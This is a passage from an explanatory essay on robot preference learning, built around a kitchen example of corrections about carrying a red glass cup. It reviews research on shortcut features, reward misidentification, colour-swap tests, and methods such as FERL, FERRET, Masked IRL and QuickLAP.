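Researchers have disputed how robust the narrowing is, in particular whether it requires all three examples to be in view together. If it does, it would be less relevant to corrections, which arrive one at a time. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each. The effect was large in the six where people saw single examples before sets of three, whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence. It vanished or reversed in the other six, where the sets of three came first, probably because people still had those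 sets in mind when they saw a single example. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed existing data and found that the timing of examples has an effect separate from their number. He also argues that the narrowing is compatible with non-Bayesian processes. The narrowing seems secure, but the explanation for it is less certain.

The evidence that people attend to where examples come from is weaker. In another experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, an experimenter either named three similar objects herself or named one and asked the learner to find two more, so both groups ended up with three similar objects and the same word for them. The group whose teacher had picked the objects took the word more narrowly, which fits the theory, because a learner's own guesses aren't a sample from the word's true meaning. But the study was small, and when Lewis and Frank (2016), in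 *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times, they found a statistically significant difference only twice. Pooled with the original results, the difference was about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of the original estimate. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the size principle more often when they know that the examples come from the category itself, though not consistently.

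A correction more closely resembles the condition in which the learner picks the objects and the teacher only says "yes", because the robot picks up a cup and the woman reacts. Learners in that condition generalised more broadly. A robot should do the same after three pushes on red glass cups that it happened to be holding.

The experimenters chose the teacher's examples in advance, so these results don't show that people choose informative examples when they teach. The learners' own choices suggest that they may not. Xu and Tenenbaum offered children a sticker for two correct picks, which gave them a reason to play safe by picking close copies of the object they had just seen. In Lewis and Frank's largest replication, which had no stickers, at least 154 adults picked close copies and 63 tried something else. A close copy will probably get a "yes", but it can't show whether the word also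 applies to less similar objects. If people teach robots the same way, they will show one red glass cup after another, and a robot that treats those cups as carefully chosen will settle on the rule "red glass".

### When she lets a cup pass

Corrections can behave like chosen examples only when the robot remembers them and forgets the uncorrected trips in between. Suppose the robot picks cups at random and carries them all high until a person pushes one down. If she means the correction for glass cups, that cup is equally likely to be any of the 16 glass cups, so the size principle's 1/16 is correct. The information comes from the cups she ignored, since a person who cared about all cups would have pushed down the first one. But this shortcut fails if the red cups are at the front of the shelf and the robot carries them more often. Recording the uncorrected trips and counting them directly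 is safer.

After the first push, the robot gives the rules "all", "red", "glass" and "red glass" a probability of 25% each. It then carries a red plastic cup across the stone at 90 cm, and she does nothing. If she is watching and always corrects what she dislikes, the robot can rule out "red" and "all", which raises "glass" and "red glass" to 50% each. Xu and Tenenbaum treat negative examples the same way, giving zero likelihood to any meaning that includes one. To separate the two remaining rules, the robot has to see how she reacts to a blue glass cup.

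How much a negative example can rule out depends on the kind of rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which studied how language models recover a concept from labelled examples, recorded whether a positive or a negative example was the first to eliminate each rival concept. Positive examples were first for about 88 to 90% of rivals when the concept required several properties together, but negative examples were first for more than 99% when any one of several properties was enough. So if the woman's rule were "anything red or glass", the robot would probably learn more from the cups she lets pass than from those she pushes.

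But she may not have been looking. If she catches an unwanted trip only 60% of the time, her silence about the red plastic cup leaves "glass" and "red glass" at 36% each and the other two rules at 14% each. If she was in the garden, her silence should not change the probabilities.

The mistake is more serious when the cup is blue glass. Suppose she is out for the afternoon, and the robot carries three blue glass cups high while assuming that she catches 90% of errors. It multiplies the likelihoods of "glass" and "all" by 0.1 for each trip, which leaves the true rule, "glass", at 0.05%. If the robot had assumed that she catches every error, "glass" would be at zero, and no later push could raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Part of the problem is that the robot counts one absence three times. A better model would use a single probability that she was out for all three trips.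 If that probability were 10%, "glass" would fall only to about 5%, which a few pushes could reverse.

A camera could check whether she is facing the robot, and her expression may also help. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016), people smiled or nodded at a robot's correct moves and frowned or looked away at its wrong ones. Some people were much more expressive than others, and some reactions didn't match the robot's performance. Looking away is hard to interpret because it can mean either that she missed the trip or that she disliked it.

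Her attention may also drop just after a correction. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* notes that people might assume a robot won't make the same mistake twice. After pushing a red glass cup down, she could reasonably think she has corrected how the robot handles glass, and stop watching before it carries the blue one across the floor.

People may not bother to correct a small error, so if the robot carries a plastic cup needlessly low and she doesn't correct it, the robot should also treat her silence as almost no evidence that she wants the cup low.

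### What each error costs

In this kitchen, the robot may break glasses by carrying them too high if its rule is too narrow, or waste time carrying other cups low if its rule is too broad. To compare these costs, suppose the robot drops one cup in a hundred, a glass costs £10, and a glass breaks if it falls from 90 cm but not from 60 cm. Carrying a glass high then costs an average of 10p per trip in breakages, while carrying any cup low costs 2p in extra time. The table gives the cost of carrying each of the 40 cups once, when she meant glass.

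| Rule the robot follows | Cost of low trips | Cost of breakages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, as she meant | 32p | 0 | 32p |
| Red glass | 8p | £1.20 | £1.28 |
| Red | 24p | £1.20 | £1.44 |
| All cups | 80p | 0 | 80p |

"All cups" gets 24 cups wrong and "red glass" only 12, but "all cups" is cheaper. If a low trip cost more than about 3.3p, "red glass" would be cheaper, so being too broad isn't always the safer error. In a restaurant where the robot carries hundreds of plastic cups an hour, someone might well prefer to lose the occasional glass.

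The robot can act without committing to one rule. With these costs, it should carry a cup low whenever the probability that the cup needs care is above 20%, since 20% of 10p is 2p. If it applies the size principle, the probability for blue glass is 21% after the first push, so it carries those cups low, but only 1.6% after the third, so it carries them high. Her second and third corrections were both right, but they led the robot to put 12 cups at risk. If it treats the cups as chance examples, the probability is 50% for blue glass, 50% for red plastic and 25% for blue plastic, so it carries every cup in the house low.

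That caution protects the glass but makes the mistake harder to discover. A robot with too narrow a rule will eventually carry a blue glass cup high, and the woman will either push it down or have to sweep up the broken glass. The robot can learn from either. A robot that carries everything low gives her little reason to intervene, and it never sees whether she would have accepted a plastic cup at 90 cm. To find out, it could choose its next scene, as Losey and O'Malley's robot does, and carry a red plastic cup high while she is watching.

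## When the reward is learned from raw observations

In the kitchen example so far, the robot has chosen from a list that someone wrote, such as three features or four rules. It doesn't need a list if a neural network calculates the reward directly from raw observations, which may be camera images or the full state of the scene (every joint angle and object position). This helps in one respect, because a picture of a glass cup contains evidence that the cup is glass. But the network doesn't have to use that evidence, and can instead use anything else in the picture that predicts what the person wants.

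Such a network often learns from comparisons. The woman watches two trips, A and B, and says which she prefers, or the robot treats a push as a preference for the corrected motion over the planned one. The usual assumption about her choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(she prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the network's total reward for trip A, so the formula is the Boltzmann model with only two options. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make her choices as probable as possible. If every trip she compares involves a red glass cup, red and glass are confounded, and a network that responds to red can fit her choices as well as one that responds to glass. With listed features, the squared penalty gave red and glass the same weight, but a neural network may rely almost entirely on colour.

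### Why colour tends to win

A network can detect red from little more than the values of a few pixels, but to detect glass it has to pick out highlights and see-through edges and tell them apart from the shine on plastic. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which property networks learn when an easy one and a harder one predict the answer equally well. They trained networks to sort images of simple shapes into three classes. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to sort the images perfectly. The test images combined properties from different classes. A small blue triangle, for instance, might belong to class 1 by its size, class 2 by its shape and class 3 by its colour, so the network's answer showed which property it had learned.

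All three kinds of network the researchers trained sorted the test images by colour almost 100% of the time. Two scored 33.3% on the other properties, which is chance level for three classes. The third also learned a little about size, shape and orientation. The results varied little over ten runs from different random starting points. When the researchers left colour out, the networks mostly used size instead.

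Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by how short a description each property needs. Many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. An earlier paper, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), suggests a compatible explanation based on speed. Its networks needed far more passes through the data to learn symbols than simpler cues, so a network given both would reach a good answer through the simpler cue first. The paper also found that when some of the simple cues were misleading, the network also used the harder cue, so a few blue glass cups in the training data should help.

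*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a property predicts the answer from how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it. In photographs of birds, the background often correlates with the type of bird, and networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would with the same data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the right answer. A cupboard where nine of ten glass cups are red therefore seems to encourage reliance on colour in two ways, since colour predicts well there and is also easier to learn.

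All of these networks sorted pictures, whereas a reward network scores motions. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence about rewards in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They describe a person who wants a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys and who always sees a large red box next to a small blue one. A reward network can match all her choices by colour alone, and may then prefer a small red box to a large blue one. The researchers simulated this by pairing colour with size during training and then swapping the colours. Their method also trains the network on the person's stated reasons, and under shifts of this kind it was up to 1.5 times as accurate as methods they compared it with.

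The same fault affects robots that learn movements directly, without a reward. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the training data, but each occurred more often with one background colour. The paper's method, which estimates which demonstrations cause failures, picked out the horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Larger models have the problem too, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains them specifically to disregard camera angle, lighting and background.

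### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

A reward network can predict a person's held-back comparisons correctly even if it has learned the wrong property. Suppose the woman compares 1,000 pairs of trips with the red glass cup, and the robot holds back 100 of them from training. A network that has learned "red" instead of "glass" still predicts all 100 correctly, because those trips use the same cup.

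Suppose the robot can now bring her a drink in any cup. The reward has a weight of −1 on red-height and none on glass-height, so a ten-step trip with the red glass cup at 60 cm scores −6, while a trip with a blue glass cup scores 0 at any height. The robot therefore chooses the blue glass cup and, if the high route is a little shorter, carries it across the stone at 90 cm. Maximising the reward has led the robot to a case where the reward is wrong, and none of the 100 comparisons could have revealed the error.

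Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this effect in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used each task's true reward to generate the comparisons, so the simulated person never made a mistake. They trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons, every possible pair from 324 motions, and checked it on 1,770 new ones. They then used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to find the behaviour with the highest learned reward.

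| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour above the good, so the trial-and-error method was not simply failing to find the best behaviour. In Reacher, the learned reward gave 45.0 points to the arm trained on it and only 3.4 to the arm trained on the true reward.

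The bad Reacher arm folded up and spun. Eight of the 13 numbers in the network's input were irrelevant to the true reward, including each joint's turning speed. In the training motions, faster turning was very weakly correlated with better performance, and the network had learned a small positive weight for it. Even a small weight can do a lot of harm when the arm turns much faster than it did in training. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance to the target in metres, plus 0.01 for each unit of turning speed. If speeds in the training motions range from 0 to 5, turning adds at most 0.05 points, so the reward correctly ranks any two motions whose distances differ by more than 5 cm. But an arm that spins at 200 units gains 2 points, twice what it would gain by moving a metre closer.

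When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance on Reacher improved greatly, and it improved more as they removed more of them. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the problem came from a relevant input. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but nearly all the training motions approached the mouth from the front. The network therefore learned that moving further in that direction was always better, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

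Missing information was even more harmful. When the researchers hid the food from the network, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, also without seeing the food. The robot therefore didn't need to see the food to feed someone, but the network needed that information to learn why one attempt was better than another. Similarly, a kitchen robot whose camera can't distinguish glass from plastic can carry cups low, but it can't learn which ones the woman wants carried that way.

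More comparisons helped some tasks much more than others. From 780 comparisons to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in feeding, from 4% to 10% in Reacher, and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. In a fourth task, where a simulated animal runs and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once there were several thousand comparisons. Forward speed was one of the inputs, so the network didn't have to derive it from others. Scratching is a complicated combination of contact, movement and force, and it improved drastically only when the researchers added an input for whether the robot had scratched. This fits the work on images, since the networks did well when the input contained the relevant property directly.

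Accuracy on new comparisons didn't reliably show which of two rewards was better. When the simulated person's choices were noisy, some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Penalising the robot for straying from the kind of motion in the training data made its behaviour even worse.

These were small networks with two hidden layers, trained on tables of numbers instead of images, so the percentages are weak evidence about the reward networks of 2026. The reason for the failures doesn't depend on size, though, and larger networks didn't reliably do better in the study. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), which calls the fault reward confusion, describes a related failure that a correct reward wouldn't prevent. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training,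 and a program rewarded for reaching the coin can learn to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

### A colour-swap test

A more informative check is to break the link between colour and material deliberately and see which one the reward follows. Anyone who can run the reward network on edited images or in a simulator can do this:

1. Record the red glass cup crossing the kitchen at 90 cm and again at 60 cm. Calculate the reward for both trips and subtract, which gives the gain from carrying the cup low.
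2. Turn the cup blue in both recordings. Keep the motion, the lighting and everything else the same, and calculate the gain again.
3. Go back to the original recordings, turn the glass into red plastic, and calculate the gain a third time.
4. Express each drop as a percentage of the original gain.

The test uses the gain because the reward for a single trip can be misleading. A network might add 5 points to every trip with a red cup, whatever the height. That would look like a strong response to colour, but it wouldn't change how the robot carries a cup that someone has handed to it. It would matter if the robot could choose the cup, so the tester should note the added points as well. The percentages are also easier to compare than points, since different networks may use different scales.

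For the rewards from the kitchen example, the test gives these results:

| Learned reward | Gain lost when red becomes blue | Gain lost when glass becomes plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, as she meant | 0% | 100% |
| Red added to glass, equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| Red in place of glass | 100% | 0% |
| Red joined to glass | 100% | 100% |
| Height of any cup | 0% | 0% |

Neither swap alone distinguishes all the rewards. The colour swap gives 100% for both "red" and "red and glass", and 0% for both the correct reward and one that treats all cups alike. Together, the two swaps give a different pair of results in each row. After the first push in the earlier example, when height, glass-height and red-height all had a weight of −0.3, each swap would remove a third of the gain.

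A real network won't give such round numbers, because its output changes a little with almost any change to the picture. The tester should repeat the swaps over many trips and compare their effects with the effect of an edit that can't matter, such as a different pattern on a distant curtain.

Scimeca and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they used images in which the properties disagreed to identify which one a network relied on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses it to define one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies more on the first when the two conflict. Tien and colleagues instead measured how the reward responds to a tiny change in each input. That worked well for joint speed, which is a single number. Colour in an image is spread over thousands of pixels that change together, so it is easier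 to change all of them at once.

The test covers only the properties somebody thought of changing, so a reward that passes the colour test might still depend on the cup's size or the shelf it came from. Scimeca and colleagues found that age, gender and ethnicity together didn't account for how well their networks had sorted photographs of faces, so the networks were probably using something else that nobody had labelled. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that its measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns after another one.

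An edit can also change more than the tester intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, though they seemed to be using its colour. Someone who recolours a glass cup in an image may also darken it or paint over the highlights that mark it as glass, which lowers the gain even if the network is using material correctly. Changing only the material is even harder, because plastic reflects light differently from glass. A real plastic cup also weighs less than a glass one, so the readings from the robot's motors change even when its motion doesn't.

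The result holds only for the motions in the test. A reward can be correct on ordinary trips but wrong at speeds or heights that never occurred in training, as in Reacher. The tester should therefore include the trips the robot makes after it has optimised the reward. The test also can't determine whether a dependence on colour is a mistake. If the red cup was a present from the woman's daughter, colour may be what the reward should depend on.

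### Teaching a feature by itself

If the woman confirms that colour is irrelevant, an engineer can train the network on recoloured copies of the same trips, or use a mask to keep colour out of the reward. But the network may still be unable to recognise glass, and training it to do so with more comparisons is slow. Hwang and colleagues point out that each comparison supplies at most one bit of information, and that this bit reflects everything the person cares about at once.

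*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem in two. The person first teaches the robot the missing feature, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it. The method, FERL, begins when the robot finds that none of its known features explains a push. The robot stops and asks for feature traces. To teach the robot to keep a mug from passing over a laptop, the person places its hand directly above the laptop and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this several times, in different directions and from different heights.

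She doesn't have to put a number on anything. The robot assumes only that the feature falls steadily along each trace, that all traces start at the same high value, and that they all end at the same low one. (She can state a percentage if a trace starts or ends somewhere in between.) A neural network φ turns the state of the scene, s, into a value for the feature, and the robot trains it with the same kind of formula as for comparisons of whole trips:

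P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

loss = −Σ log P(earlier above later) − λ Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

The first sum covers every pair of moments within a trace and trains the feature's value to fall from start to finish. The second covers pairs of starting points from different traces, and pairs of end points, and trains the values in each pair to be similar. If two starting points have equal values, both probabilities are 0.5 and the pair adds 1.39 to the second sum. If their values differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the pair adds 2.25. The constant λ weights the second sum. Without this sum, the network could give the start of one trace a lower value than the end of another.

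A short movement supplies a lot of data this way. In the experiments, a trace averaged 31 recorded moments, which make 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs that should be equal.

The researchers compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. In each of three tests on a robot arm, the robot already had two features and lacked a third, such as distance from the laptop. One of the known features, the tilt of the coffee cup, had zero weight in the true reward, so that the tests included an irrelevant feature. FERL received up to ten traces, while the other method received up to ten demonstrations, which were about twice as long and which the researchers chose to be as informative as they could. On 10,000 positions spread over the arm's reach, FERL's reward was closer to the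 true one at every amount of data. FERL's reward improved with more traces, but the other method's did not consistently improve with more demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues later added a study in which twelve people dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. The features learned from their traces were much better than an untrained network's. When the robot lacked only one feature, the resulting rewards were still better than those learned from expert demonstrations. When the robot had to learn every feature from these people, FERL had no reliable advantage over the demonstrations, but that comparison favored the demonstrations because they came from an expert using a real arm. All twelve people had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach.

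FERL also suffered from the problem it was meant to solve. The full scene state consisted of 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the feature network often learned accidental correlations among them. The researchers cut the input to 36 numbers but still had to separate positions from orientations. Teaching one feature at a time gives the network a smaller problem, but the network can still learn the wrong feature.

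Traces fail for the red glass cup for two reasons. The robot asks for them only when its known features can't explain the push, and red-height already explains it. Even if it did ask, the woman would have to lower the red glass cup from a height, and height, red-height and glass-height would all decrease together along the trace. Moving an arm is a good way to teach a robot about places and distances, but it doesn't change the cup's material.

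### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues therefore let the person change the scene. In their method, FERRET, the robot replays the same motion while the person moves or alters objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's speed, posture and path stay the same, they can't explain why the scene has become better. Scene edits can also express wishes that have nothing to do with the arm. For example, no correction to the robot's motion can convey that the person wants a cup moved further from a laptop.

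In the scene with an irrelevant cup beside the laptop, moving the laptop helped because it changed the hand's distance from the laptop but not from the cup. Suppose the robot's hand is above the laptop and 20 cm from the cup. If the person pulls the arm 40 cm directly away from both, the hand's distance from the laptop grows from 0 to 40 cm and its distance from the cup grows from 20 to 60 cm. Both grow by 40 cm, so the trace doesn't reveal which object mattered. If the hand stays put and the person slides the laptop 40 cm away, the distance from the laptop grows from 0 to 40 cm while the distance from the cup remains 20 cm, so only the laptop can explain the improvement.

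Arm movements had misled all four models, and the one that came close to the right answer from scene edits was what Ngui and colleagues call the relational model. For each object, it receives the hand's position relative to that object, two measures of distance, the object's type and attributes, and the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. A small network gives each object a score, and the model combines the scores with a formula that stays close to the highest one:

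combined score = τ log Σ exp(score / τ)

With the paper's value of τ = 0.5, a laptop score of 2 and a cup score of 0 combine to 2.01, so the cup has almost no effect. The model then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Because all positions are relative to the hand, moving a laptop 40 cm to the left produces the same numbers for that laptop as moving the hand 40 cm to the right, so the model can learn the same feature from either kind of correction.

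The original FERL network couldn't connect the feature to the laptop, even with scene edits. Two other models represent the scene as a network of linked objects and infer the relations between them. These models learned to avoid the laptop but kept the robot away from a much larger area than necessary. The relational model therefore succeeded partly because the researchers had chosen in advance which relations to give it.

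Another test was closer to the glass cup problem because the right behaviour depended on a property of the object in the robot's hand. The robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. The researchers gave it ordinary traces with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with the closed cup, meaning that every point along the movement was equally good. FERL learned to avoid the laptop with both cups because its input didn't include whether a cup was open. The two models that work out relations for themselves had almost no error with the closed cup. The model that did best in this test was not the one that did best with the ambiguous scene. Ngui and colleagues suggest that models that work out relations for themselves may be better at learning how a feature depends on an object's attributes.

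In this test the arm moved and the scene stayed fixed. The two cases differed because the robot saw both cups and learned that one of them didn't matter. The woman could provide the same contrast by carrying a red plastic cup around the kitchen and marking the trip as "no preference". Moving the red glass cup wouldn't help, because it would still be both red and glass. She would have to replace it with a cup that differs only in colour or only in material. The researchers' system makes such replacements easy because it shows the robot and the objects in virtual or augmented reality, where a person can change an empty cup into a full one and nothing can break.

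The evidence for FERRET is preliminary. The researchers ran each condition five times on traces they made themselves, and they entered the attributes by hand, including whether an object was open, fragile or hot. A robot with a correct "fragile" label for every cup already has most of what it needs to understand the push, and someone still has to write the list of attributes, just as someone had to write the list of features. The researchers plan to replace the labels with descriptions that a network learns. They also plan a user study, which would show when people choose to correct the scene instead of the robot, and whether their edits separate the properties the robot needs to tell apart.

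## What the person's words can settle, with a language model's help

Suppose the woman says "careful, that's glass" as she pushes the arm down. The push alone is equally likely under all four rules (glass, red, red glass and all cups), because the robot had picked up the cup before she stepped in. But she chose the words, and someone worried about red cups would hardly mention glass. Say she would use a sentence like this 50% of the time if her rule covers glass cups, 10% if it covers only red glass ones, 4% if it covers all cups and 1% if it covers red ones. A robot that starts with 25% on each rule ends up with 77% on "glass", 15% on "red glass", 6% on "all" and 2% on "red". The percentages for what she would say are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the order of the rules.

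"Careful" and "glass" together also suggest that her reason is the risk of breakage, which applies to a china plate too, though she didn't mention plates. But the robot can't learn from her words whether to carry the cup at 60 cm or 30 cm, or how long a detour the low route is worth. The push is better evidence for that, so most methods that use words also use movements.

### Rules from words, before language models

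A robot can learn a lot from corrections that all use one fixed type of sentence. In *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019), a program stacked ten coloured blocks into a tower while a simulated teacher objected in writing to any move that broke a rule or made another block impossible to place. A typical objection, "No, put red blocks on blue blocks", can mean either that every red block must sit on a blue one or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The program also had to learn which colours count as "red", since its input gave only the numerical colour values of each block.

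It resolved both problems by assuming that a correction must conflict with whatever it corrects. If the teacher points at a tower in which a red block sits on a yellow one, the move has broken only the rule about red blocks. If a yellow block sits on a blue one, the move has broken only the rule about blue blocks. The program worked out the rule and the colours together, so each correction also gave it some evidence about which blocks count as red.

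For comparison, another program received only the "no" and the pointing. When the teacher pointed at the tower, it could conclude only that blocks coloured like this one mustn't go on blocks coloured like that one. When the teacher pointed at a leftover block, it could narrow the rule down to two candidates, then break one to see whether the teacher objected. Even on the simplest problem, which had one rule, it finished with 25 rules. The program that used the words found the right rule there, and it made fewer mistakes on all four problems. Its advantage was clearest when three rules shared the word "red", because it could learn from the word which shades to treat alike. The teacher could say "maroon" instead when a rule covered just that shade, so the words determined how general a rule was as well as which property it concerned.

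Appelgren and Lascarides used colour only as a stand-in for properties that are harder to recognise, such as weight and fragility. Their teacher followed a fixed strategy that was built into the program, and every colour word the teacher used belonged to a rule. But a person in a kitchen might say "not so high", or "watch it", or "that was my grandmother's". Later systems therefore pass the person's sentence to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which can handle wording that no engineer planned for.

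### Training the reward to ignore what doesn't matter

In Masked IRL (inverse reinforcement learning), Hwang and colleagues use the language model to select which parts of the scene a reward may depend on. The input is a set of demonstrations, each with an instruction. In their coffee-mug task, 19 numbers describe the scene, giving the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table.

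If the instruction is vague, such as "stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. It then proposes a fuller instruction that would explain the detour, such as "stay away from the table". Next, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene and writes a mask, with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. Finally, a neural network learns the reward from the demonstrations. Its training minimises the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations plus λ times a masking loss:

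masking loss = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with part j changed) − r(s)|

The sum covers every moment s of the demonstrations and every part j of the scene, and mⱼ is the mask's mark for that part. The method changes a part by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it. If the part is marked 0, any resulting change in the reward adds to the loss. Parts marked 1 contribute nothing, so the reward can depend on them freely.

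Suppose the scene describes the red glass cup by its height and two other numbers, "glass" and "red", both equal to 1. A network that has learned to use both properties equally gives a reward of −height × (0.5 × glass + 0.5 × red). The mask marks red as irrelevant. Adding 0.5, the average random number, to "red" while the cup is at 90 cm changes the reward by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. If the network had learned −height × glass, the reward would not change. Both rewards fit her demonstration equally well, so even a small λ favours the one that uses only glass. The masking loss in effect adds a version of the colour-swap test to the training.

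In simulation, Masked IRL was up to 15% better at picking the preferred of two motions than a method that gave the network the same instruction as an extra input but used no mask. Masked IRL also needed up to 4.7 times less data. Without a mask, nothing stopped the other method's network from relying on irrelevant parts of the scene.

The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real arm and checked which test motion each reward ranked highest. Its shortfall from the best available motion was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL than with the comparison method, and 59.4% smaller when the researchers supplied perfect masks. This is more convincing than accuracy on comparisons, which Tien and colleagues found can be high even when a reward leads to bad behaviour. But the test only ranked existing motions, so it didn't include the strange ones a robot can find when it optimises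 freely, such as the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' study.

The masks themselves were good but not perfect:

| Instruction | Marked parts that really mattered | Relevant parts that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified by the model | 70.5% | 88.2% |

Most of the masks' errors were failures to hide something irrelevant. With a clear instruction, the masks never hid anything relevant, but with a clarified one, they hid about 12% of what was relevant. The clarification step produced a correct instruction 76.4% of the time, and the researchers tested it only on preferences about a single feature.

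### One update from a push and a remark

Masked IRL needs a collection of demonstrations, whereas QuickLAP, by Abi Nader and colleagues, changes the weights after one push and one remark. A language model first produces a mask of the features the remark is about. A second query then gives each feature a shift μ (how far and in which direction its weight should move) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Both queries include the remark, the current weights, a scene description and ΔΦ, the change in each feature that the push caused.

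The mask sets V, the variance of the robot's prior for each weight, which is large for the features in the mask and tiny for the rest. The confidence sets S, the variance of the proposed shift, which is close to zero for a confident proposal and very large for an unconfident one. The update for each feature is then

new weight = old weight + (S × ΔΦ + μ) / (S/V + 1)

When S is very large, this reduces to V × ΔΦ, which is the plain weight update with V in place of the step size α. When S is close to zero, the weight changes by μ, and the push has almost no effect.

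The paper doesn't give values for its constants, so the ones here are illustrative. In the kitchen, ΔΦ is −0.3 for height, glass-height and red-height, and all three weights start at zero. She says "careful, that's glass". The mask picks out glass-height, which gets V = 1, and the other two get V = 0.01. For glass-height, the model's proposed shift is −0.9, with enough confidence to make S = 0.25, so the new weight is (0.25 × −0.3 − 0.9) / 1.25 = −0.78. For the other two, the proposed shift is zero, with no confidence, so S = 100 and each weight moves by only −0.003. If she just says "careful!", the mask covers all three features, the proposed shift is zero, and the result is almost the same as if she had said nothing.

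| She says | Height | Glass-height | Red-height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| "Careful!" | −0.297 | −0.297 | −0.297 |
| "Careful, that's glass" | −0.003 | −0.78 | −0.003 |

With the last row of weights, the robot gains 0.24 points by carrying either kind of glass cup low and almost nothing by carrying a plastic one low. On the route where going low loses the robot 0.2 points, it now handles all four kinds of cup correctly after one correction, compared with three without words.

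The mask alone would not have been enough. Without the language model's proposed shift of −0.9, glass-height would get −0.3 and the other two −0.003. Those proportions are right, but a low trip with a glass cup would gain only 0.09, and the robot would keep carrying the cup high. The rest of the weight comes from the proposed shift. The words "careful, that's glass" don't specify its size, so the model has to estimate it from the push and the current weights. When Abi Nader and colleagues left out that physical information, performance fell.

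They measured error as the average squared difference between the learned and true weights after scaling, so only the proportions counted. In one simulation, a robot arm had to avoid a block, and pushes away from the block also moved the arm away from its goal. The error was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP, a reduction of 56%. For a simulated car near a traffic cone and a puddle, the error fell from 0.594 to 0.076, a reduction of 87%. Of these two results, only the driving one matches the paper's headline reduction of over 70%.

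In these simulations, a version that used the model's proposals but ignored the push in the update did about as well as the full method. The full method did better when fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voices. The error was 0.58 with pushes alone, 0.57 with the model's proposals alone and 0.46 with both, a reduction of about a fifth. The simulated remarks had each corresponded to a single feature, but people said things like "move to the right lane", and one person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The participants preferred QuickLAP to both alternatives. They found it more understandable and collaborative than learning from pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

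A pilot study with twelve experts and a robot arm also favoured using language over pushes alone. In both studies, the researchers showed participants the behaviour to teach, so neither study tested how well QuickLAP works for people's own preferences.

### Editing the list of features

QuickLAP can adjust only the features the robot already has. For a robot with no feature for glass, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, propose ALGAE, which uses a language model to find what is missing. It works in a loop:

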